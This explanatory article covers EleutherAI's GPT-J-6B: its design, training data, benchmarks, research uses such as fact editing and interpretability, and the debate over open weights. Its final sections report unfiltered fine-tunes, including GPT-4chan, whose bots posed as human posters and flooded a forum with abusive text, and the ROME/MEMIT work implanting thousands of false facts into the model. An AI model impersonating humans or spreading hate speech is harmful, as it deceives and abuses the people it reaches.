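# GPT-J-6B: EleutherAI's open language model and its unfiltered uses

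## How GPT-J-6B was built and released

GPT-J-6B is an English language model with six billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released it in June 2021 through EleutherAI, a volunteer research group formed on the chat service Discord a year earlier. Anyone could download the weights, run them on their own machines, alter them and sell the result. Researchers used the model to study how language models work inside, and hobbyists and companies retrained it to write fiction and to act as a companion. In March 2023 the Belgian press reported the suicide of a man who had talked for six weeks to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-J.

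Sources give different release dates for GPT-J-6B. The web address of Komatsuzaki's launch post contains the date 4 June 2021, other accounts give 9 June, and the citation suggested by the model's two developers gives May.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-J takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and GPT-J's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. To produce a paragraph, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks one token using those probabilities and adds it to the text.

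Training uses text that people have written. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm as a penalty. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this with new text.

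A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, and the most likely continuation is not necessarily true. In his launch post, Aran Komatsuzaki gave GPT-J a passage about badgers and asked whether a wolverine is the same as a badger. When the program always took the most likely token, the answer was short and correct. When it picked at random from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, the answer began correctly, then grouped wolverines with dogs and foxes, and ended with the claim that wolverines and badgers do not differ at all.

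### Why EleutherAI wanted an open GPT-3

In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a family of models with up to 175 billion parameters. InfoQ (2021) reported that OpenAI kept the trained model to itself and offered an API instead. Customers could send text to the model and read its output, but they could not inspect the model or freely change its weights. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 for people who, as EleutherAI now puts it, "wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open". Stella Biderman, who later led the group, told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's decision had held back research on the technology's limitations and biases.

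GPT-J was something of a side project. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that it first trained two smaller models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B, and left them in storage for months before releasing them in March 2021. Its main effort was a much larger model, for which the cloud company CoreWeave had promised graphics processors. While a global chip shortage delayed the processors, the group used its spare time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, to train the mid-sized GPT-J.

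Komatsuzaki and Wang did most of the work. Komatsuzaki proposed and planned the project, chose the configuration and advised Wang, who wrote the code and ran the experiments. Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends chips to researchers, supplied the computing power. EleutherAI gave general assistance, and Leo Gao ran the baseline evaluations. Komatsuzaki said the project had taken far fewer person-hours than other large models, and credited the software tools.

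### The design

GPT-J is a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. Komatsuzaki stayed close to the design of the GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 parameters. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which 28 layers update in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately by expanding its list to 16,384 numbers and then reducing it to 4,096.

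Most of GPT-J-6B's parameters are in its 28 layers. In each layer, attention uses four 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, or 67 million parameters, and the feed-forward block uses two 4,096 by 16,384 matrices, or 134 million. That makes about 5.6 billion across all the layers. Most of the rest are in two tables, one that turns tokens into lists of numbers at the start and one that turns such lists into token probabilities at the end. The model can attend to at most 2,048 tokens at once, so in a long conversation it can no longer use the opening.

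Attention runs in 16 parallel "heads", each working on 256 numbers. Komatsuzaki made the heads twice as large as those in the comparable GPT-3 model because this noticeably sped up training with little loss of quality.

Attention also needs some way to represent word order. For each token, a head computes one vector called a query and another called a key, and the inner product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much information passes between them. That product contains nothing about where the two tokens stand. GPT-3 adds a learned vector for each absolute position. GPT-J uses rotary position embedding, a method that the researcher Jianlin Su had published only months before. It takes the coordinates of a query or key two at a time, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and turns it through an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position m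 turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. If q and k are the two points written as complex numbers, and a star marks the complex conjugate, their inner product becomes

Re[ q e^(imθ) · (k e^(inθ))* ] = Re[ q k* e^(i(m−n)θ) ]

Only the distance m − n is left, so tokens at positions 10 and 7 have the same relative position as tokens at positions 1,010 and 1,007.

GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 dimensions in each head, in 32 pairs, each with its own θ. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 0.00013, or roughly a quarter of a radian over the whole context. This range of speeds lets the model represent both short and long distances between tokens. In EleutherAI's tests with Wang's code, models of about 1.4 billion parameters learned about 30% faster with rotary embedding than with learned absolute positions. For EleutherAI's next, larger model, Black, Biderman and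 colleagues (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022) again rotated a quarter of the dimensions, because that gave the best balance of quality and speed in their early experiments.

The other change concerns the order of work inside a layer. In the usual transformer the feed-forward block starts from the result of attention:

h = x + Attention(LN₁(x))

y = h + FeedForward(LN₂(h))

Here x is the layer's input, y its output, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and spread. GPT-J computes both blocks from the same input and adds the results:

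y = x + Attention(LN(x)) + FeedForward(LN(x))

The gain comes from less communication between chips. Mesh Transformer JAX, the library Wang wrote for the project on top of Google's JAX software, splits each large matrix into pieces, one per chip. Each chip computes a partial sum of a block's output, and the chips must exchange and add these sums to get the full output. In the sequential layer, they must do this after attention, because the feed-forward block needs the complete h, and again after the feed-forward block. In the parallel layer, each chip first adds its partial sums from both blocks, so the chips need only one exchange. The backward pass, when the program works out how to change the parameters, also needs one fewer exchange per layer.

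Black and colleagues reported that the arrangement increased throughput by 15% in Mesh Transformer JAX, with comparable loss early in training. They did not report a comparison over a full run, but they used the same arrangement in their own 20-billion-parameter model.

### The Pile

EleutherAI had to make its own training data because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's. Around New Year 2021, the group released the Pile, 825 GB of mostly English text from 22 sources. Black and colleagues sort these sources into academic writing (medical papers, court opinions, patents), web pages, books, dialogue (film subtitles, chat logs, the European Parliament) and a miscellany that includes program code and emails from the bankrupt company Enron. GPT-3's training data came from web pages, books and Wikipedia, so GPT-J's included a good deal more technical material.

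EleutherAI had no right to distribute some of this text. One component, Books3, held copies of books from Bibliotik, a file-sharing site, and an anti-piracy group had it taken offline in August 2023. In July 2024 Proof News and *Wired* found subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos in the Pile, and many of the videos' creators called it theft. In June 2025 EleutherAI and several partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, which contains only works whose licences allow this use, and trained two models on it. GPT-J's weights still reflect its training on the original Pile.

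### Training

According to *GPT-J 6B*, EleutherAI's model card (a description for users) on Hugging Face, the model was trained on 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps. That is about 1.05 million tokens a step, which matches 512 passages of 2,048 tokens each.

A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token: two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. For GPT-J this gives

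6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations,

the figure on the card. The largest GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³, about twenty times as much.

Komatsuzaki reported a training speed of 151,000 tokens a second on a TPU v3-256 pod, a cluster of Google's chips. At that rate, training on 402 billion tokens would take just under 31 days. He said it actually took "roughly five weeks", an average of about 133,000 tokens a second. Pauses for saving, testing and restarting could account for the difference, though he did not explain it. GPT-Neo 2.7B had trained at 148,000 tokens a second on the same hardware with less than half the parameters, so the new code did more than twice as much computation per second.

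### How good it was

The model card compares how models score on four tests when given no worked examples. The models predict the last word of a passage in LAMBADA, choose the most sensible continuation of a scene in HellaSwag, identify the noun that an ambiguous word refers to in Winogrande, and choose the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task in PIQA.

| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Winogrande | PIQA |
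|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | 69.7% | 66.1% | 65.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 70.3% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 76.2% | 78.9% | 70.2% | 81.0% |

GPT-J matched or scored slightly below the GPT-3 model of its size, and scored well below the largest GPT-3 model. The small differences deserve little weight because OpenAI measured the GPT-3 figures in the table, while EleutherAI scored its own models with its own testing software. EleutherAI cautions on the model card that the two sets of scores "might not be directly comparable".

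GPT-J is more fairly compared with Curie, a GPT-3 model that EleutherAI could test through OpenAI's API with the same software. OpenAI had not confirmed Curie's size, but Black and colleagues take it to be the 6.7-billion-parameter version. Curie scored 69.3% on LAMBADA, slightly below GPT-J, and 68.5% on HellaSwag, over two points above it.

The training text may also have contained test questions. EleutherAI never removed them from the Pile, and OpenAI failed to remove some of them from GPT-3's data. Either model's scores could be too high, and the table doesn't show by how much.

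Komatsuzaki's samples give a better feel for the model than the percentages do. GPT-J wrote its own addition and subtraction problems and solved them correctly. When asked to prove that every cyclic group is abelian, a beginner's exercise in abstract algebra, it wrote something that looked like a proof but wasn't one. It also listed, as a fun fact, the false claim that geese can fly at 1,000 miles an hour.

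GPT-J's lead among open models was short. EleutherAI noted in its second retrospective that by the end of 2022 the largest public model had reached the size of the original GPT-3. The open-weight models of 2026 carry out long programming jobs, while GPT-J could barely finish a function.

### What came with the weights, and what did not

Wang put two versions online, a 9 GB one that was enough to run the model and a 61 GB one that included the data needed to continue training it. The notes that accompany his code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *mesh-transformer-jax* page, include a guide to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of text. A single small TPU unit could fine-tune the model at about 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. At that rate, fine-tuning could give the model a new style or subject in far less time than the original training,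 which took five weeks on a pod.

EleutherAI released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them for any purpose, provided that they keep the legal notices. EleutherAI could not recall copies that other people had made, so it had no means of stopping a use it disliked.

People often call GPT-J and its descendants "unfiltered". The word covers three different absences, and they call for different remedies.

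- **No screened training data.** EleutherAI picked the Pile's sources for quality and variety but left offensive text in them. The card describes the collection as "known to contain profanity, lewd, and otherwise abrasive language".
- **No training to refuse.** OpenAI tuned ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer and can teach it to turn down harmful requests. GPT-J had no such training. Given the start of a cruel or dangerous text, it will tend to carry on in kind.
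- **No moderation layer.** This is a separate check that blocks or replaces unsafe text while the model is in use. It is no part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded copy has to add one.

The base model was unfiltered in all three senses. Developers can add filters to a product that uses it by fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests or by adding a moderation layer. The effects of unfiltered training data are harder to correct after training. In 2025, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that removing dangerous subjects from the data before training can make a model less able to give harmful information without making it worse at other things.

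In its card for GPT-J, EleutherAI now warns developers that the model is "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation", is not a product in itself, and "cannot be used for human-facing interactions". Developers in 2021 probably never saw this warning, because the same part of the card explains how GPT-J differs from ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. The edit history of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021) repository shows that the card dates from 5 August 2021, two months after the release, and that an editor "updated the use section" on 29 March 2023, which is the most likely date for the warning. The first reports of the Belgian death appeared the same week, but nothing in the history connects the two.

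An undated older copy of the card, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, lacks both the warning and the ChatGPT passage. But in it EleutherAI already recommends that a person "curate or filter the outputs" before anyone publishes them, and tells users never to rely on the model for facts. Wang's notes to the code contain no warning about deployment.

### The argument over releasing the weights

EleutherAI had expected objections and answered them in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Its first argument was that some important safety research, especially on what happens inside a model, requires the weights, which researchers without a rich employer could not get. EleutherAI reasoned that GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, so models of that size were safe enough to study, and that it was better to study them before more dangerous ones arrived. But it said it would not release a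 model with, say, a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do.

EleutherAI also argued in the post that secrecy had already failed. In its view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that the method was simple and worked. Any well-funded actor could now repeat it. EleutherAI expected the worst 1% of dangerous actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them. On disinformation, the group compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society had coped with faked pictures without banning the software. It considered putting a model behind a paid API close to "security theatre".

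Other people's experiments on GPT-J soon bore out the prediction that releasing it would help research. The argument that withholding it would be futile is weaker than it looks, because it applies only to governments and large companies that could train a model of their own. Small start-ups and lone hobbyists could never have rented a cluster for the five weeks of training that the free download spared them. They could also do harm without meaning to. The post discusses runaway AI, bad actors and propaganda, but not the risk to a lonely or ill person talking to a carelessly built product.

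In his weekly newsletter, *Import AI 253*, Jack Clark directed his complaint at Google, which had supplied some of the computing for an open copy of a rival's model and had hardly acknowledged it. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director at OpenAI, did not accept all of EleutherAI's arguments, but he gave the group credit for setting them out where others could judge them. He asked whether Google's official policy was that language models should "proliferate on the open internet", and who inside the company had made the decision. Perhaps nobody had, and the TPU Research Cloud simply granted one more request for chips. Wang and Komatsuzaki both thanked the programme by name, but neither the code's notes nor the launch post includes a statement from Google about why it helped.

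## What researchers learned from GPT-J

Researchers who downloaded GPT-J could stop the program partway through a prediction, copy the numbers that each layer had produced (its activations), replace some of them, and let the program run on to see how the prediction changed. OpenAI's API did not allow this with GPT-3. Researchers could also rewrite individual weights or train GPT-J further. Other people could repeat an experiment exactly because a downloaded file stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model behind an API. University groups could afford the equipment. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran all their experiments on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory and estimated that anyone with the same card could reproduce them in two days.

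### Finding and changing a fact

A GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" will probably continue with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that produce such answers. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same sentence three times.

1. In the clean run, the program records the activations at every token and layer.
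2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model has lost much of its information about the subject.
3. In the last run, it keeps the noise but restores one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the second run to the third measures how much that one activation matters. The program repeats the third run for every token and layer and averages the results over many facts.

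In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks contributed far more at that token than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's name. A follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), traced 501 facts in GPT-J and picked out the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8.

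To test the idea, the first team tried to overwrite facts in those blocks with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a memory. The vector k that enters the matrix is a key, and the product Wk is the value stored under it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The program runs the model on the tower's name after 50 short random texts and averages the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. The average is k\*.
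2. Find the value. By gradient descent, the program searches for a vector v\* that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject otherwise stays what it was.
3. Change the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*, so the new fact is stored. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse makes these unwanted shifts as small as possible over such text.

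Researchers edited GPT-J to implant 2,000 false statements, testing one edit at a time. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the question was reworded. For related subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the true answer remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also implanted the false statements, but the true answer remained more probable for only 10.3% of related subjects.

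ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, computes one update for thousands of facts and spreads it over layers 3 to 8, so no single matrix changes much. Meng and colleagues used it to put 10,000 false facts into GPT-J in about seven and a half hours. In the table below, a low fluency score means the text is repetitive.

| GPT-J after 10,000 edits | False fact preferred | Also when rephrased | Related facts intact | Fluency |
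|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 294 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 590 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 620 |

These edits work in one direction only. Changing the model's answer to "Tim Cook is the CEO of" does not change its answer to "The CEO of Apple is".

A successful edit does not prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing with editing on GPT-J and found that tracing gives almost no guidance on which layer is best to edit. An edit can override a fact in a layer where tracing finds little sign of it.

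The side effects are worse when edits are made one after another, as they would be to keep a model up to date. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME to make sequential edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first nearly every edit succeeded, but damage to related facts slowly built up. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit caused the model to lose the earlier edits, fail to take new ones and fail ordinary language tests. These "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Sequential edits with MEMIT led to the same two phases.

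Researchers trying to fix this were still using GPT-J in 2025 and 2026, usually beside a Llama 3 model. Keeping GPT-J lets them compare new methods with earlier ones, and *EvoEdit* (2025) still edits it in layers 3 to 8. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that older editors destroyed nearly all general ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method preserved most of it through 20,877, with similar trends on GPT-J. *BetaEdit* (2026) describes another method that still worked on GPT-J after 10,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) retested a leading editor on four models, of which GPT-J withstood the edits best. GPT-J's scores dropped at 5,000 edits and then almost fully recovered, but the study leaves open whether the recovery is real or a measurement flaw. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the most stable sequential methods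 are equivalent to making all the edits in one batch, which is how MEMIT got its original results.

### Adding by rotation

Komatsuzaki's launch post showed GPT-J solving addition problems it had generated itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark later worked out much of how the model adds. They tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered 80.5% correctly.

They began with the vectors that represent numbers after the first layer. One component rises steadily with the number. Others repeat, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number a as

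h(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

where C is a fitted matrix that places these nine numbers among the model's 4,096 dimensions. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial. On the dial with period 10, for example, the hand shows the last digit.

With numbers in this form, adding them means turning the hands. For 38 + 47, the angles are:

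| Period of dial | 38 | 47 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 169.2° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

The steadily rising component can then distinguish 85 from 185. Attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token of the question. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the possible answers.

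Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a close fit alone would not show that it does. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the vector that their formula gives for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activation. It rose by 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the activation that, like the helix, was nine numbers long, and by 3.09 with a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix from the activations harmed the model's addition about as much as deleting the activations altogether.

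The account has a gap at its centre. The vectors contain cosines and sines, not angles, so turning one hand by another requires multiplication, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the feed-forward blocks compute something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's vectors for numbers must have further structure. Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right, fitted the helix account less well and may use additional methods.

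More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to sums were off by exactly 10. These errors are more likely to come from the last step of the calculation than from forgotten carries. In that step, the scores for possible answers peak at numbers 10 apart, and a peak next to the correct answer is sometimes the highest. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, as they would be if GPT-J were forgetting carries.

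### Larger models and common falsehoods

GPT-J learned both arithmetic and popular errors by predicting text. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. When asked what happens if you draw a pentagram, for example, GPT-J answered that you will be possessed by the devil. The researchers discarded early questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which left 437, and then wrote 380 more without that check. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and they scored informativeness separately.

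| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9% | 74.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0% | 78.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% |

A human with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The smallest model was more truthful than GPT-J partly because it said little, and it gave fewer answers that were both true and informative. Evasion doesn't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-J still scored 12% below the smallest model on a multiple-choice version, where a model cannot evade. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the small ones. They attribute the larger models' lower truthfulness on the original questions to their more accurate prediction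 of human text, including the false things that people often write.

Larger models did not keep scoring lower for long. By early 2022, other groups had tested newer models, and Lin and colleagues added the results to their paper. Among the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, scores rose slowly with size. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for honest answers, and without that training, scores again fell with size. In 2023, OpenAI similarly found that the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that training on human feedback then brought a large gain. The decline therefore seems limited to base models of GPT-J's generation. Later scores are hard to compare with theirs because the test's questions and answers have been online since 2021.

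### Teaching GPT-J new skills

Two other teams used GPT-J's output as training material. For *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose GPT-J because its weights and fine-tuning code were public and it could already produce reasoning good enough to train on. Their method starts with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions that have answers but no reasoning. GPT-J writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question, and the program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. When GPT-J gets an answer wrong, the program gives it the correct one, prompts it for reasoning that leads there, and then removes the hint from the saved text. The program fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything it has kept and uses the improved model for the next round.

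On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with only the worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR raised this to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times the size of GPT-J. On school maths problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on the answers.

The method's weakness is that the program checks only the answer, not the reasoning. A random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad arguments get into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues showed that their loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers later trained reasoning models using reinforcement learning on checkable answers at far larger scale.

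Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught GPT-J to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search. They showed the model a few examples of tool calls and had it insert calls of its own into ordinary web text. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for instance, a useful call divides 400 by 1,400 just before the text gives the percentage. The program carried out each call and compared two penalties for predicting the words that followed:

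L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the penalty when the model is given the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of two penalties, one with no call and one with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. The program kept only the calls that passed this test, and the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the text that contained them. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool and inserts the result.

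On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, against 7.5% for plain GPT-J and 14.0% for the largest GPT-3. With the tools switched off, it scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. Search helped less, raising the score on the TriviaQA quiz from 43.9% to 48.8%, still well below GPT-3's 65.9%. Toolformer could not feed one tool's result into another. The method was also wasteful, since more than a million documents gave only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

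### Wider use and successors

In March 2023 the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J on about 50,000 instructions with answers to make the first version of Dolly, a model that followed requests much as ChatGPT did. That September the industry group MLCommons added GPT-J to MLPerf, its benchmark of computing speed, so chip makers competed to run it fastest at summarizing news articles. The researcher Jieh-Sheng Lee built versions for patents and for law. EleutherAI had moved on to GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, but the MEMIT experiments needed at least two graphics cards for that model and only one for GPT-J. EleutherAI's 2023 Pythia suite was a better choice than either for studying how a model changes with size or during training. GPT-J is a single finished model, and it differs from the smaller GPT-Neo models in design as well as size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of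 size in comparisons like the one in TruthfulQA. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI published 154 snapshots of each from different points in its training.

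## Fiction, 4chan, crime and companionship: versions without safeguards

EleutherAI notes in GPT-J's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, that it had not tuned the model for "writing genre prose, or commercial chatbots". Other people tuned it for both. Because GPT-J had no safeguards to remove, anyone who wanted a story writer or companion that never refused could start from it.

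### Fiction and role-play

In early 2021, many people who wrote stories with a language model used AI Dungeon, Latitude's text adventure game, which ran on GPT-3. Some players wrote sexual scenes involving children, and Latitude added a filter in April under pressure from OpenAI. Players complained that the filter also blocked harmless text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and that Latitude's staff could read private stories it flagged.

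GPT-J appeared about six weeks later. NovelAI, a subscription service for writing fiction, opened the same month and soon offered Sigurd, a version of GPT-J tuned on fiction. NovelAI promised to encrypt users' stories and not to censor them. Two of its developers, known online as Kurumuz and Finetune, had helped convert GPT-J to Hugging Face's Transformers format, and EleutherAI thanks them for this in the model card.

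Hobbyists made versions that anyone could download. The developer of lit-6B took GPT-J, already trained on the Pile, and tuned it on about 2 GB of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. Some of the texts began with labels for author, genre and style, so users could request a certain kind of story by writing similar labels. Pygmalion-6B followed in January 2023 as an alternative to Character.AI, a commercial role-play service that blocks sexual scenes. Its developers tuned GPT-J on 56 MB of dialogue, some of it machine-generated, and warned that the model could produce X-rated text and was unsuitable for minors. Neither model was trained to refuse requests or came with a moderation layer.

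Some people disliked filters for reasons unrelated to pornography. A model trained to refuse requests for neo-Nazi propaganda may also refuse to write a Nazi character's dialogue in a novel. Researchers had similar complaints. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student in data science, called GPT-3's restrictions "deeply annoying" in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) and thought they distorted results. People who ran a downloaded model on their own machines also had privacy, and no company could change the model halfway through a story.

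The developers of lit-6B and Pygmalion-6B described their training text, so it's fairly clear what they added to GPT-J. The effects are much less well documented. The developers did not measure how often their models wrote something harmful, and the complaints about filters come mostly from people the filters obstructed rather than people they may have protected.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, fine-tuned GPT-J on 3.3 million threads from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Many users of the board post racist and antisemitic messages. The threads came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, a public research dataset of more than 134 million posts, according to the essay *Automated Trolling*. He named the model GPT-4chan and presented it in a video on 3 June 2022.

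By then Kilcher had already let the model post on /pol/. Mellor (2022), in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics*, describes a first bot and then nine more, which made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. Over two 24-hour periods, the bots posted 30,000 times, about a tenth of everything on the board. These figures come from Kilcher himself. His connection appeared to be in the Seychelles, and users wondered who was writing from there in every thread. Some suspected a government agent. Users recognized the bots by their empty posts. People on /pol/ often post a picture without words, and the model had learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture. After Kilcher removed the bots, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

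GPT-4chan was unfiltered in all three senses, and Kilcher chose training text that made it far more abusive than plain GPT-J. Nobody checked the posts before they went up, and the bots posed as people. When Cramer tried the public demo with harmless tweets, one reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. She pointed out that Kilcher needed GPT-J because GPT-3's restrictions would have prevented the project.

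Kilcher put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but the company at first kept the model, reasoning that Kilcher had documented its faults and that researchers could learn from it. The company did disable the tool for trying the model on the site. A few days later it rushed out a feature for restricting access, then blocked all downloads. The Gradient (2022) counted more than 1,400 downloads before the block, and one user put a copy on the Internet Archive.

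The critics objected to different things. Cramer, posting as KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, accepted training a model on 4chan and testing it, but not letting it post 30,000 times. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Adelaide, objected most to the free download. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved an experiment that exposed unwitting teenagers to such posts, and proposed that researchers apply for access to the model, as they do for some medical data. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement that condemned the deployment but said such a model might help detect hate speech. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Antonis Papasavva, the dataset's lead author.

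Kilcher told Vice that the project was "a prank and light-hearted trolling" and that his bots were milder than the rest of /pol/. He had published the model but not the code that ran the bots, which he considered the hard part. He asked his critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2 or plain GPT-J could not have.

His critics named likely harms but no actual case of harm. Andrey Kurenkov, an editor of The Gradient who signed the statement, replied there that the finished model saves a would-be harasser several steps, even if a skilled person could do the same with GPT-J. The dispute over the download was therefore about how much those steps matter, and neither side had data. Kilcher's challenge is a poor defence of the posting, because he experimented on people without their consent and did not measure the effect on them. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI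 bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022), he said that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all.

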